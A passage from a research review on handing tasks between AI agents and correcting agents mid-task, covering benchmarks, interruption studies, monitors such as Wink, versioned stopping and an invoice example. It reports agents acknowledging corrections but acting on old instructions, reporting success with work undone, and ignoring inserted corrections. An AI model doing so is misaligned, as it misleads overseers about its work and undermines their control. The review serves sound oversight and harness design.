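| Qwen | 46.4 (99) | 52.5 (41) | 51.4 (53) | 50.8 (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5 (49) | 49.2 (21) | 44.2 (33) | 43.6 (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3 (175) | 49.2 (73) | 43.6 (123) | 44.8 (125) |

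Having any record cut the median number of actions and results by 20% to 59% and the text processed by 42% to 63%. The effect on success was smaller, and the summary and the structured notes reliably raised the solved rate only for Devstral. The complete log did best throughout, but it lengthened the typical opening prompt to 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the summary or the structured notes.

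Records were especially useful after a failed test, because the files alone don't show what the first agent tested, what failed or why it changed the code. The overall solved rates overstate how well the second agents did, because at 61 of the 181 handoff points the task was already solved and the agent only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where work remained and nothing was newly broken, agents given only the files solved between 14% and 24% of tasks, and the best record raised this to between 24% and 28%.

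### Repeating an operation recorded as complete

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents act on what a record contains. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks. In 300, the receiving agent has to identify the code relevant to a software problem that another agent has begun to investigate. The other 739 are invented scenarios in which it has to continue a conversation, a series of tool calls or a progress report. Six models took over at the same points, with either the most recent part of the transcript or structured notes of equal length.

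The notes helped all six models find the relevant code, mainly because they retained, on average, 93% of the relevant file locations that the first agent had come across, while the recent transcript retained 13%. In the continuation tasks, the notes raised the share of tasks in which a model met every requirement by 7 to 12 percentage points. But when the scoring also required the correct order status, only GPT-5.4 still benefited. The other five models did worse with the notes, though most of those declines could be due to chance.

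GPT-5.4 also tried the continuation tasks with other kinds of information:

| Information supplied | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured notes | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 85.3% |

Even with a complete history, the model missed a requirement in two-fifths of the tasks. Giving it the correct current state helped far more, partly because this supplied some of the answers. The gap still suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out what is true now from a list of past events.

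The researchers then looked at 19 order-handling tasks in which the notes explicitly recorded that the agent had already updated the customer's address. The six models made 114 attempts with these notes and repeated the update in two of them, one by DeepSeek V3.2 and one by Qwen 3.5 Plus, both on the same task. The only remaining step on that task was to submit a report. Qwen never submitted it, so its run contained both a repetition and an omission. With the recent transcript, which also recorded the update, no model repeated it on any of these tasks.

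A good record usually prevents repetition, but not always. These two errors, both on a single task, are too few to establish a rate, and updating an address twice does no harm. But if an agent made thousands of payments, even one repeat in a few hundred would be serious. More complete notes would not have prevented the two errors, because the models already had the relevant fact. Preventing them would take a safeguard outside the model that blocks the second request, such as an idempotency key.

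Results across all six models were similar. Structured notes raised the rate of correctly reporting completed work from 77.3% to 87.3%, but the rate of making the right number of updates stayed at about 95%. So if a new agent correctly reports what its predecessor did, a supervisor has still learned little about whether it will repeat that work.

### Checking the whole plan before the new agent acts

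*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that relies less on the new agent's reading of the record. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent selects invoice INV-42, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. A second model takes over before the receipt is sent. It must not pay again, choose a different invoice or report that the task is finished.

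In their method, residual completion, the harness first draws up a contract from the user's request, the accepted history and the services' receipts. The contract lists what is already fixed and what the new model still has to do, and the new model cannot change it. The new model then plans all the remaining work, using a copy of the environment where one is available. Before the new model can change anything real, the harness compares the whole plan with the contract and rejects it if it pays twice or never sends the receipt. A guard that inspects one action at a time would miss the unsent receipt, since there is no action to inspect. Finally, the harness carries out the plan and counts an item as done only when the real service returns a matching receipt.

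Deng and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini starting each task and GPT-5.5 taking over in about 60% of cases.

| Arrangement | Average success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 takes over directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With a contract, checking one action at a time | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With a contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| Full method | 70.8% | $38.80 |

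GPT-5.4-mini averaged 58.5% when it did every task alone, so a direct handoff to the stronger GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing. GPT-5.5 averaged 69.6% working alone from the start, and the full method roughly matched that at about a third of the cost on an average benchmark. In an audit, the harness rejected 43 plans before they changed anything, and 25 of those omitted something the contract required.

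The contract can be incomplete. It captured 62 of the 68 changes that the audited tasks required, missing six updates that the request only implied. In two of those six cases, the agent reported success with work still undone. The contract also keeps earlier choices in force even if they were wrong. If the user confirms INV-42 and then realizes it was the wrong invoice, the old contract would still require the new model to use it, so the harness would have to write a new contract.

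## Corrections that arrive while an AI system is working

A user who confirms the wrong invoice and then notices the mistake has to correct an agent that is already working. Software developers often do this. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on real projects. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers stopped the agent partway through 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's work on it. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then corrected the work, rejected it or reported that it had failed. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

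These developers had chosen to publish their session logs, and a language model classified their objections, so the rates may not hold for other users or other agents. Most turns were short, with a median of about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. About one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and a correction at the end of such a turn may require undoing far more work. Few of the developers seem to have changed their goals. Baumann and colleagues classed the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user was an expert with a stable goal who kept correcting the details.

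### How a correction reaches the model

A correction has no effect until the harness adds it to the model's context. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. The harness can halt that reasoning, insert the correction and let the model carry on from the same point. This delivers the correction as early as possible, but it requires direct control over how the model generates text. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) could use this method only with open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own machines, because commercial services did not allow it.

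Alternatively, the harness can hold the correction in a queue until the current step ends and then include it in the next prompt. If the current step is a payment, the payment goes through before the agent sees the correction. Queued corrections can also depend on one another. *CohortFlow* (2026) describes an agent that selects groups of patients for medical research. The agent takes corrections in the order they arrive and updates the task after each one before interpreting the next. Otherwise, "make that 60" might change an age limit that the previous message had already removed.

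The harness can also stop the agent immediately, add the correction and restart it. This prevents new actions under the old instruction, but it may discard unfinished reasoning, and a request already sent to the bank can still take effect.

### Why a correction demands more than a pause

Unlike a pause, a correction can invalidate some of the agent's work, and the agent has to identify which parts. Suppose an employee stops the invoice agent after invoice 18 and tells it that the hourly rate is £80, not £90. The agent must use £80 from invoice 19 onwards. It must also find what it did with the old rate, which could include eighteen sent invoices, a spreadsheet of totals and a message telling the finance department how much to expect. The employee mentioned none of these. The customers' addresses are still correct, so the agent should not change them.

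The old rate also remains in the agent's context, where it may appear dozens of times while the new one appears once. (The correction itself can disappear later, if compaction drops it.)

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, investigated why models keep using information that has been replaced. In a test much like Wang and Sun's, they repeatedly changed an item's value in a long text and asked for the current value. Of 333 errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, 331 were earlier values of the same item.

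The model still held the new value. In a related test with conversations about users' preferences, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current value from Qwen's internal state. When the model answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of about 85%. The failure seems to lie in attention, the process by which a model weighs different parts of its context. If the current value receives r times as much attention as each of k old values, its share of the total is r/(r + k), so with twice the attention of each of four old values, it gets only a third. Guo and colleagues found that old values received a larger share of Qwen's attention when it answered wrongly. Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of the errors, which is good evidence that attention helped cause them.

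Repeating the old value can make a model more likely to give it as the answer. The researchers included a sentence that explicitly described the old value as out of date. When they moved that sentence closer to the question, Qwen's rate of old answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave no old answers in either case. A correction phrased as "£80, not £90" might therefore mislead a weak model but not a stronger one.

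Newer models handle simple replacements well. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 questions correctly in texts with 256 old values. Newer models make more errors when the current state depends on a long chain of changes. In warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses reached the length limit before finishing. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the current state directly. A current model should therefore register one clear correction easily, but it may have difficulty tracking the current state of a task that people have revised many times.

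### Traces of the old goal in finished work

An agent that registers a correction may not revise the work it affects. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes in a confident executive style. When the user explains that the memo is for engineers examining a failed launch, the assistant adds a list of causes but still makes the failure sound like a learning experience.

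Lin and colleagues tested two Gemini 2.5 models on writing, planning and coding tasks. Both models did worse when a clarification followed an ambiguous request than when the clarification came first. The success rate fell from 50% to 43% for the larger model and from 55% to 46% for the smaller one. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in code as in prose. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but changed their work accordingly in 86.4%. The researchers suggest that an early assumption becomes part of a program's structure, where small edits do not remove it.

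In a small follow-up test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed all the measured traces. However, the models are old, and the larger one also judged the results. The original requests were ambiguous rather than wrong, so a correction that simply reverses an instruction might be easier to follow.

### Interrupting a model's reasoning

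In a paper that first appeared in October 2025, Wu and colleagues interrupted models in the middle of mathematics and programming problems. They first recorded each model's reasoning as it solved a problem without interruption. They then cut the reasoning at a set fraction of its length, from 10% to 90%, inserted a message and let the model continue. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2.

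Some of the messages ended the reasoning and required an answer, others asked the model to hurry, and others changed the problem. To create the changes, the researchers altered an existing problem and used the update to restore the original. In one altered problem, the 12 best readers in each of four school grades take turns in an escape room, six at a time, for 45 minutes per group, which takes 360 minutes in total. The update changes the numbers to ten readers per grade and eight per group, which reduces the total to 225 minutes. A model that ignores the update will give a recognizably outdated answer. When the models received only the altered problems, they almost never gave the original answers, so they were not simply recalling those answers from training.

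The researchers could also compare each model with a proper control, the same model given the right details from the start.

The interruptions produced three characteristic failures:

- Reasoning leakage followed orders to stop. The models moved their unfinished reasoning into the answer, which was sometimes ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they often continued reasoning in the comments of the code.
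- Panic followed requests to hurry. On harder problems, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and the researchers attribute most of the loss in the worst cases to panic.
- Self-doubt followed updates. The models questioned whether the new information was right and often went back to the original version of the problem.

In one case of panic, GPT-OSS was calculating the chance that a lottery player had matched all four numbers, given that she had matched at least two. It had correctly counted 115 winning draws, only one of which matched all four, so the correct answer was 1/115. After the request to hurry, it ended its reasoning, wrote down the right counts and answered 1/105.

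Updates caused the largest losses, with accuracy falling by up to 60% when the new information came late in the reasoning. For updates that came 30% of the way through, the researchers attribute about 80% of the errors to self-doubt, although GPT-OSS rarely showed it. In one example, a jury's scores ranged from 0 to y until an update changed the lower limit to 1. The model alternated between the two versions, although its instructions had warned that the user might send updates. Some caution is reasonable, since a model that accepts every change inserted into its reasoning would also accept false ones. But here the model had no way to check the change, and the later message came from the user.

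A short addition to the update, written as if the model were speaking, included the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." It eliminated the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming, where Qwen3 remained especially unreliable. With the addition, continuing after an update usually took less reasoning in total than starting again, so the models were making some use of their earlier work.

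The researchers also tried sending the update as a new user message. This worked slightly less well than inserting it into the reasoning with the extra text, but better than inserting it without that text. Formatting may explain part of the difference, because Qwen3 was built to reason only once per reply and often failed to structure its answer properly after a new message.

### Corrections to agents on the web

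An agent using a website may have already filled in forms, applied filters and opened pages under the old instruction, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem has only its own reasoning to revise. Zou and colleagues studied this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of site, including an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task they wrote an incomplete, mistaken or overly restrictive first request, followed by a message that added, revised or retracted something. The message normally arrived 60% of the way through the agent's original course of action.

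The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each agent achieved the final goal. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
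| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

The final goals were the same in all three columns, so the columns can be compared. Among agents that received a correction, the kind of correction made little difference to whether they succeeded. It mattered more among agents that never received one, because an agent that keeps an unnecessary restriction may still find the right answer, but one that keeps a mistaken detail almost never does.

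This control measures only how much the correction helped, so it doesn't establish how many failures the interruption caused. Opus might have failed many of the same tasks even with the right request from the start.

Agents that had not adapted to a correction within about ten actions rarely did so later. When the correction added to the task, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within thirty. The other models levelled off in the same way, at lower rates.

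The map example shows how an agent can accept a correction and still act on the old request. A user asked whether it was quicker to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University, and the agent began planning the route from downtown Pittsburgh. The user then told it to start from Randyland, an attraction elsewhere in the city. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the new starting point but left the old one in the "From" field and reported the difference in travel times for the old route. That answer was a stale action, and the acknowledgement would have reassured anyone who did not look at the page. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and had the site recalculate both routes before answering.

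Later corrections leave more work to revise, but the evidence is mixed on whether they do more harm. Opus's success rate rose from 47% when the message came 20% of the way through a task to 57% when it came 80% of the way through, while Sonnet's fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that stronger models can build on their earlier progress, while weaker ones are hindered by it. However, Haiku and DeepSeek have identical figures at three of the four interruption points, which suggests an error in the table and makes the conclusion about weaker models doubtful.

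In a further experiment, the user sent up to three messages, each with a necessary piece of information. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 21%, 36% and 42% with one, two and three. An agent that received fewer messages was still missing part of the request, so the rise does not show that more interruptions are better. After three messages Opus had everything it needed, but it succeeded less often than in the main experiment, where a single message supplied everything missing. Spreading a correction over several messages may therefore lower the success rate, although the three messages also changed more of the request than the single one did. DeepSeek's success rate was slightly lower after three messages than after two.

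All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so current agents would probably succeed more often. The map error may also be rarer now, but any agent that leaves old settings in place can still make it.

### Late and outdated reports from other agents

When a user sends two conflicting instructions, the later one normally counts, but an agent can't safely apply that rule to new information from another agent. A main agent may give parts of a task to subagents and keep working until they report. A report can show that the main agent's work relies on a wrong assumption, but it can also be out of date. For example, one subagent may report that a program has passed its tests just before another subagent changes the code. Nothing in the report indicates that the tests need repeating.

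In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks of this kind. Their software held each subagent's report until the main agent had reached a particular stage, so that the report arrived when there was already work it might affect. For each report, they specified what the agent should change, preserve, avoid and recheck. Half of an agent's score depended on how well it did those things and half on the final result.

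In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when it received extra requirements for speed and memory. It added them and preserved the original goals but did not check the revised proposal. Because nothing was off limits in this task, only three process requirements applied, and the model met two of them, for a process score of 67%. The result was correct and scored 100%, so the overall score was the average of the two, about 83%.

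The table shows four of the eight situations and the average scores out of 100. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score.

| Report | Example | Average of nine agents | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late but authoritative | Invoice details arrive after the agent has checked its folder and summary table | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Outdated | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement for $42 | 40.2 | 53.4 |
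| Conflicting | New evidence about a slow database arrives after the agent has ranked the likely causes | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| Duplicate | A message that work is complete arrives a second time | 8.6 | 15.5 |

Duplicate reports had the lowest scores, although the right response was to leave finished work alone. The scoring may partly explain this, because an agent got zero if it ended the task before the report arrived. The scenarios also used different tasks, so differences between rows only roughly show which kind of report is hardest. Still, the requirements could be met. For three of the agents, Zeng and colleagues wrote programs that responded correctly to each report, and these scored between 96 and 99.

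They also ran the same tasks with all the reports delivered together after the subagents had finished. The agents then completed 29.7% of tasks on average, compared with 26.0% when reports arrived during the work, and all nine did better with the single batch. The subagents ran again for each version, so their reports could differ, but the consistent improvement suggests that receiving information mid-task lowers performance. Instructing three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every report raised their scores by no more than 3.5 points.

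### Cancelled and rescheduled tasks

Some corrections concern work that the agent has not yet started. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of it for AI agents. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps, choosing an everyday activity at each one and deciding whether any of its postponed tasks is due. During the week it receives 11 changes of plan: two cancellations, three replacements and six reschedulings.

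In Liu and Gabriel's example of a replacement, an agent is told to collect a filter when the counter at a hardware shop is free, and is later told to wait for a text instead. The free counter is now a retrieval cue for an intention that no longer applies, and an agent that responds to it is acting on a stale instruction.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, with several kinds of support. Without support, the models carried out 37.5% of the changed tasks on time. Prompting the agent every 30 simulated minutes to check for new information gave the best result, 47.2%. But it also led the models to perform more tasks that were not due, with 489 false alarms across the eight models compared with 199.

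An agent can miss a rescheduled task by forgetting it or by doing it at its old time, and the on-time rate does not distinguish between the two. In one run, a task had moved to 11:00, when a routine dose of medication was also due. The agent checked the clock, took the medication and forgot the other task. The on-time rate is also a rough measure because each model had only nine replaced or rescheduled tasks, and there was no matched control in which the same tasks kept their original times.

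Cancellations are easier to study in a project with a fixed set of steps. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had agents manage a purchasing project in which the user cancelled one step partway through. The user later asked how the cancelled step was going, which tested whether the agent would carry it out anyway. The user also mentioned finished steps without asking the agent to redo them. A run succeeded only if the agent did everything it should, once, and nothing else.

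Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of runs with ten steps and no reasoning before each reply, and in 55% when the researchers also showed it an accurate checklist at every turn. In most of the remaining errors, it repeated finished steps or acted on cancelled ones. In one run, it noted that the checklist marked a step as done and then did the step again. Reasoning before each reply raised its success rate to 80% with or without the checklist. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 runs when it could reason first and was told to perform each step only once. Without that rule it succeeded in 16, mainly because it took any new mention of a finished step as an order to repeat it.

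## Designing a corrective interrupt

Adding one sentence stopped DeepSeek V4 Pro from repeating finished steps, so the person who interrupts an agent has some influence over how well it resumes. A corrective interrupt has six parts: deciding when to stop the agent, bringing it to a safe state, recording its progress, wording the correction, checking that the agent has taken it up, and verifying its first actions afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these parts in people and some in AI systems, and a few are supported mainly by reasoning.

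### When to stop

The evidence on when to interrupt comes from both people and AI systems, but it is weaker than the common advice to "wait for a good moment" suggests.

People mind an interruption less at a breakpoint, the boundary between two steps of a task. For *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where each step began and ended. Sixteen others then edited documents, summarized video clips and searched for publications while a news story occasionally covered the screen. Annoyance was 56% higher when the story appeared mid-step than at a boundary most observers had agreed on. Part of that difference may come from the video task, where the mid-step story hid the clip while it was playing.

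The timing made no reliable difference to the resumption lag, though the software recorded times only to the nearest second and could have missed a small effect. The experiment did not count errors. Bailey and Konstan (2006) explain that a boundary should help because a person has released the mental resources needed for one task and has not yet committed them to the next. Programmers may take a while to reach such a moment. *Programmer Interrupted* reports that they often need at least seven minutes to move from high to low memory load, and that they especially dislike interruptions while editing code in several places.

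Some boundaries are bad places to stop, such as the one just before the final cleaning step in the doughnut-machine experiment.

*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for AI agents. Its system intervenes once, when a programming agent first tries to edit the project's source code. By then the agent has typically completed 60% of its actions, mostly reading files and running commands. The harness blocks the edit and sends the record so far to a second model, which writes a repair plan. The agent receives the plan as a user message and continues. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, a small Qwen model in the SWE-agent harness solved 65.0% of 500 tasks, compared with 50.2% without the plan. The gain was 16.8 percentage points in a second harness and 6.0 in a third.

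These results show that a mid-task plan can help, but they don't show that the first edit is the best time for one. To test the timing, Patel and colleagues restarted recorded failures from four points. At each point, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new plan from the record so far, and the agent got the same number of further steps from every point.

| Point of restart | Failed tasks then solved |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the actions | 26.7% |
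| After the last recorded reasoning step before the first edit | 34.8% |
| Immediately before the first edit | 31.1% |
| After 90% of the actions | 31.1% |

The percentages cover the 161 tasks that the researchers could restart and grade at all four points. Results at the other points did not differ reliably from those at the point PAUSE uses. The early restart did worst, perhaps because the planner had less information.

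Waiting for a breakpoint can also do harm if the agent is making a mistake. Suppose it sends a wrong invoice every 20 seconds and four remain in the batch. If the employee waits for the batch to finish, four more customers will receive a wrong bill, which she could prevent by stopping the agent before its next send. Waiting for a breakpoint helps an interrupted person remember the task, but a paused model's context does not fade, so the model gains less from the wait. It benefits mainly from having a known outcome for its last action, and for that it only needs to finish the current action, not the whole subtask.

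A sensible default is for the agent to stop before its next side effect, unless it is partway through an operation that does more harm half-finished than finished, such as a transfer that has left one account but not reached the other. This rule is based on weighing the likely harms of stopping and continuing, and no experiment has compared it with waiting for a larger breakpoint.

Someone also has to notice the problem. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch errors. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder, but most found the running record of its work illegible. The researchers then built a side chat that reads the agent's work and points out decisions the user may want to review, but can't act on the task. In a study with 16 people,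 it helped users notice what they had left out of their instructions, though it also increased their mental workload. A chat like this would let someone draft a correction before deciding whether to stop the run.

### Queued messages and full stops

A queued message, which waits for the current step to end, is less disruptive than a full stop and works well for correcting something easy to change, such as a draft. A full stop is safer when the agent is making payments or sending messages, because it might take several more actions before adapting to a queued instruction.

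In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) tested a way to correct programming agents at Meta automatically without fully stopping them. At fixed intervals, a second model checks the agent's record for signs that the agent has ignored instructions, become stuck in a loop or repeatedly misused a tool. If it finds one, the harness inserts a correction into the conversation after the agent's next action. The agent keeps working during the check, so a correction can arrive late.

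In 5,194 sessions with one correction, 90.9% of agents recovered, meaning another model judged that the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress. The rate was 79.1% in sessions with several corrections. These figures have no matched control, and some agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed agents recovering on their own when a correction arrived late.

Controlled comparisons show that the corrections helped, but much less than the 90.9% recovery rate implies. The system found problems in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched for them, and in 15.1% when it also corrected them. In a separate 15-day trial, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often in sessions with the system switched on.

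In a sample of the failed recoveries, the agent had ignored the correction 37% of the time. An inserted message alone is therefore not enough for an agent that is about to spend money. The evidence for choosing between a message and a full stop comes only from AI systems, and it covers each method separately. Nobody has compared the two directly on tasks with irreversible actions.

### Reaching a safe state

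An agent is in a safe state when it can take no further action under the old instruction and its completed actions are known. The harness first blocks new tool calls. It then queries the receiving services about any unanswered requests and stops any other agents or scheduled jobs that belong to the old plan. It saves a checkpoint only after completing these steps.

Output can continue after a model is stopped because the server may have already produced text that is still waiting for delivery. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, measured this with vLLM, a program for running language models. Across 18 trials, 170 tokens from the old plan reached the recipient after the order to abort.

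Their system, RETIRE, prevents this with versioned execution. Each attempt at a task has a version number, and the server checks the number again at the moment of delivery. When the user changes the plan, the handover has five stages:

1. The server makes the new version current, which revokes the old version's permission to deliver output.
2. It stops starting work for the old version and prevents unfinished work from changing saved data.
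3. It identifies the part of the old context that the new plan shares.
4. The new version starts from that part, so the model need not process it again.
5. The server clears away the remains of the old version in the background.

In the same test, no obsolete tokens got through, and the new plan's first token arrived a median of 17.1% sooner than with an ordinary abort and restart. Another test replayed the timing of 24 real interruptions to coding agents, which had occurred in bursts within two minutes. With ordinary aborts, the server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens and made progress on only three of nine final plans. With RETIRE, it delivered none and made progress on all nine.

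A tool call is also text from the model, so this check could block an old payment request that is still in the server's queue. It cannot recall a request that has reached the bank, and RETIRE leaves such actions to the agent's own software. A harness could extend this design by labelling every tool call with the version of the instruction that prompted it and rejecting calls with an old label, but the researchers did not test this.

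The evidence for this part comes mainly from AI systems. Nurses do something similar when they finish a task before attending to an interruption, but observations of this habit do not show how much it reduces errors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. High-risk systems include certain ones used for recruitment and credit scoring, but an ordinary invoicing agent would probably not qualify. The article sets no procedure for correcting and resuming a system after the halt.

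The version of the Act adopted in 2024 applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's current text shows which dates apply.

### What to record

Evidence from both people and AI systems supports keeping records of unfinished work. Programmers are a useful comparison for coding agents because both return to files that show only part of what they were doing.

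Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. A new session began after at least 15 minutes without activity. In sessions that included editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute only 10% of the time and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time. More detailed records from 12 of the programmers show that they looked elsewhere in the code before their first edit in all but 7.5% of sessions.

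Interruption is not the only cause of the delay. The recordings do not show why a programmer had stopped or whether she returned to the same task, and programmers probably spent some of the time finding faults in the program. The recordings suggest that the last line edited is rarely a sufficient retrieval cue. When programmers continued in the section of code they had last edited, they started within a minute in 35% of cases.

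Parnin and DeLine (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume work. A laboratory experiment then compared notes with two automatic records of recent activity. One summarized the activity using the names of program elements, and the other listed it in order with extracts of code. Programmers with either record completed their tasks at twice the rate of those with notes alone. They strongly preferred the chronological record, but it did not produce clearly better results than the summary.

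Koushik Sen reached a similar design for AI agents, described in *KISS Sorcar* (2026). When his coding agent runs out of context during a long task, it continues from a written account. Simply asking for a summary of the work led to poor continuations. Sen got better results by asking for a chronological list of actions, with reasons and code extracts, and telling the next session not to redo completed work. He reports this from his experience as a developer, without measurements, so the agreement with the programmers' preference is suggestive at most.

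After a correction, the agent needs to know which results still hold, as well as having a chronological account of the work. The tests of task-state records and handoffs support stating this directly. A useful record therefore lists each item, its outcome, the instruction or value it was based on, and what remains to be done. The outcomes should come from the mail service or the bank, because an agent's own report can be wrong.

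The alternative is to discard the interrupted run and start again with the corrected request. Patel and colleagues compared resuming with restarting on 223 failed programming tasks. With the same plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, resuming solved 79 and restarting solved 81, but restarting needed twice as many calls to the model. Restarting was safe in that experiment because each new attempt began with a fresh copy of the project, but the invoice agent can't reset its customers' inboxes.

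### How to word the correction

Evidence on wording comes almost entirely from AI systems, since most experiments on people left the task unchanged during the interruption.

The clearest finding is that a correction should say what to do. In another part of the PAUSE study, the researchers resumed the 223 failed tasks with different messages:

| Message on resumption | Tasks then solved |
|---|---|
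| None | 4.0% |
| A warning that the agent's last reasoning might be wrong and a request to reconsider | 5.8% |
| A plan written by the agent's own model | 5.4% |
| A plan written by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% |
| A plan written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% |

Asking the agent to reconsider worked little better than sending no message. A plan helped only if it came from a stronger model, so the gain came from the quality of the advice rather than from having a plan. A user who knows the correct tax rate or the right folder should include it in the message, because the agent lacks that information.

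A bad correction can also make a successful run fail. Patel and colleagues resumed 178 runs that had originally succeeded. Ten failed when resumed without a new message, ten failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 failed with plans from a weaker Qwen model. The ten failures without a message show that simply restoring and continuing a run can change its result.

The earlier experiments on corrections suggest further precautions. The message can state the new value without repeating the old one and tell the agent to discard anything based on the old assumption. It should also make clear that it comes from the user and specify what to do with finished work.

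A model can disregard even a carefully worded correction. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes advisory instructions from permission rules and other technical restrictions, which software enforces. If the agent must not contact six customers again, the harness should block their addresses as well as tell the agent not to use them.

### Checking that the agent has taken up the correction

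Asking the agent to repeat the correction is a weak check, because agents in both the map example and the coding tests acknowledged a change without carrying it out. Reading patients' details aloud did not help the chemotherapy nurses either. A better check is to look at something the correction should have changed, such as the total on a draft invoice.

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for programmers that combines fully stopping the agent with this kind of check. The tool shows which stored rules a coding agent refers to as it works. In the paper's example, an online shop has a rule that the server must calculate each order's total from its own stored prices. The agent refers to this rule while announcing that it is reading the total from the customer's request, which breaks the rule. The programmer stops the run, writes a correction and marks it as mandatory,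 and the agent continues.

After the run, a separate branch of the conversation checks the full record against the rules and reports whether the agent followed each one, so it can catch violations the agent has not mentioned. If the programmer makes a rule mandatory for the next turn, the tool ensures that the agent receives it, but the agent can still break it.

The researchers compared MemoSync with automatic storage and a shared text file, two other ways of managing an agent's memory. The 132 participants each built parts of two rental websites. Those with MemoSync scored 59.8% of the available points, compared with 47.7% for automatic storage and 51.1% for the text file. They also judged more accurately whether the agent had applied a rule. On a five-point scale, their judgements differed from an independent assessment by an average of 0.19 points, less than half the difference for participants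 with automatic storage.

This supports checking the agent's work against its rules. It does not show how much the stop button contributed, because participants with MemoSync also had better tools for choosing, editing and reusing rules. Nine programmers later used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One stopped a run after seeing the agent refer to a wrong rule, and another came back from writing a paper to find that the audit had caught a rule violation.

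### Verifying the first actions

For people, the UNRAVEL results suggest that a check of the first step after an interruption is the most valuable one.

Agents may need a longer check. The web experiments suggest watching roughly the first ten actions, or requiring approval for the first few that have side effects. If the old instruction still affects the work after that, fully stopping the agent again is probably better than waiting.

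Evidence from both people and AI systems therefore gives some support for the timing of such checks, but their benefit is less certain. The chemotherapy nurses' reminders to take a last look were only one of several aids, and no experiment has isolated the effect of verifying an agent's first actions after a correction.

### An example with ten invoices

Suppose an agent has to send each of ten customers an invoice for £1,000 plus tax. Its instructions give a tax rate of 20%, so each invoice comes to £1,200. After it has sent six, an employee discovers that the rate should be 10%, which makes the correct total £1,100. The agent has saved a draft of invoice 7 but not sent it.

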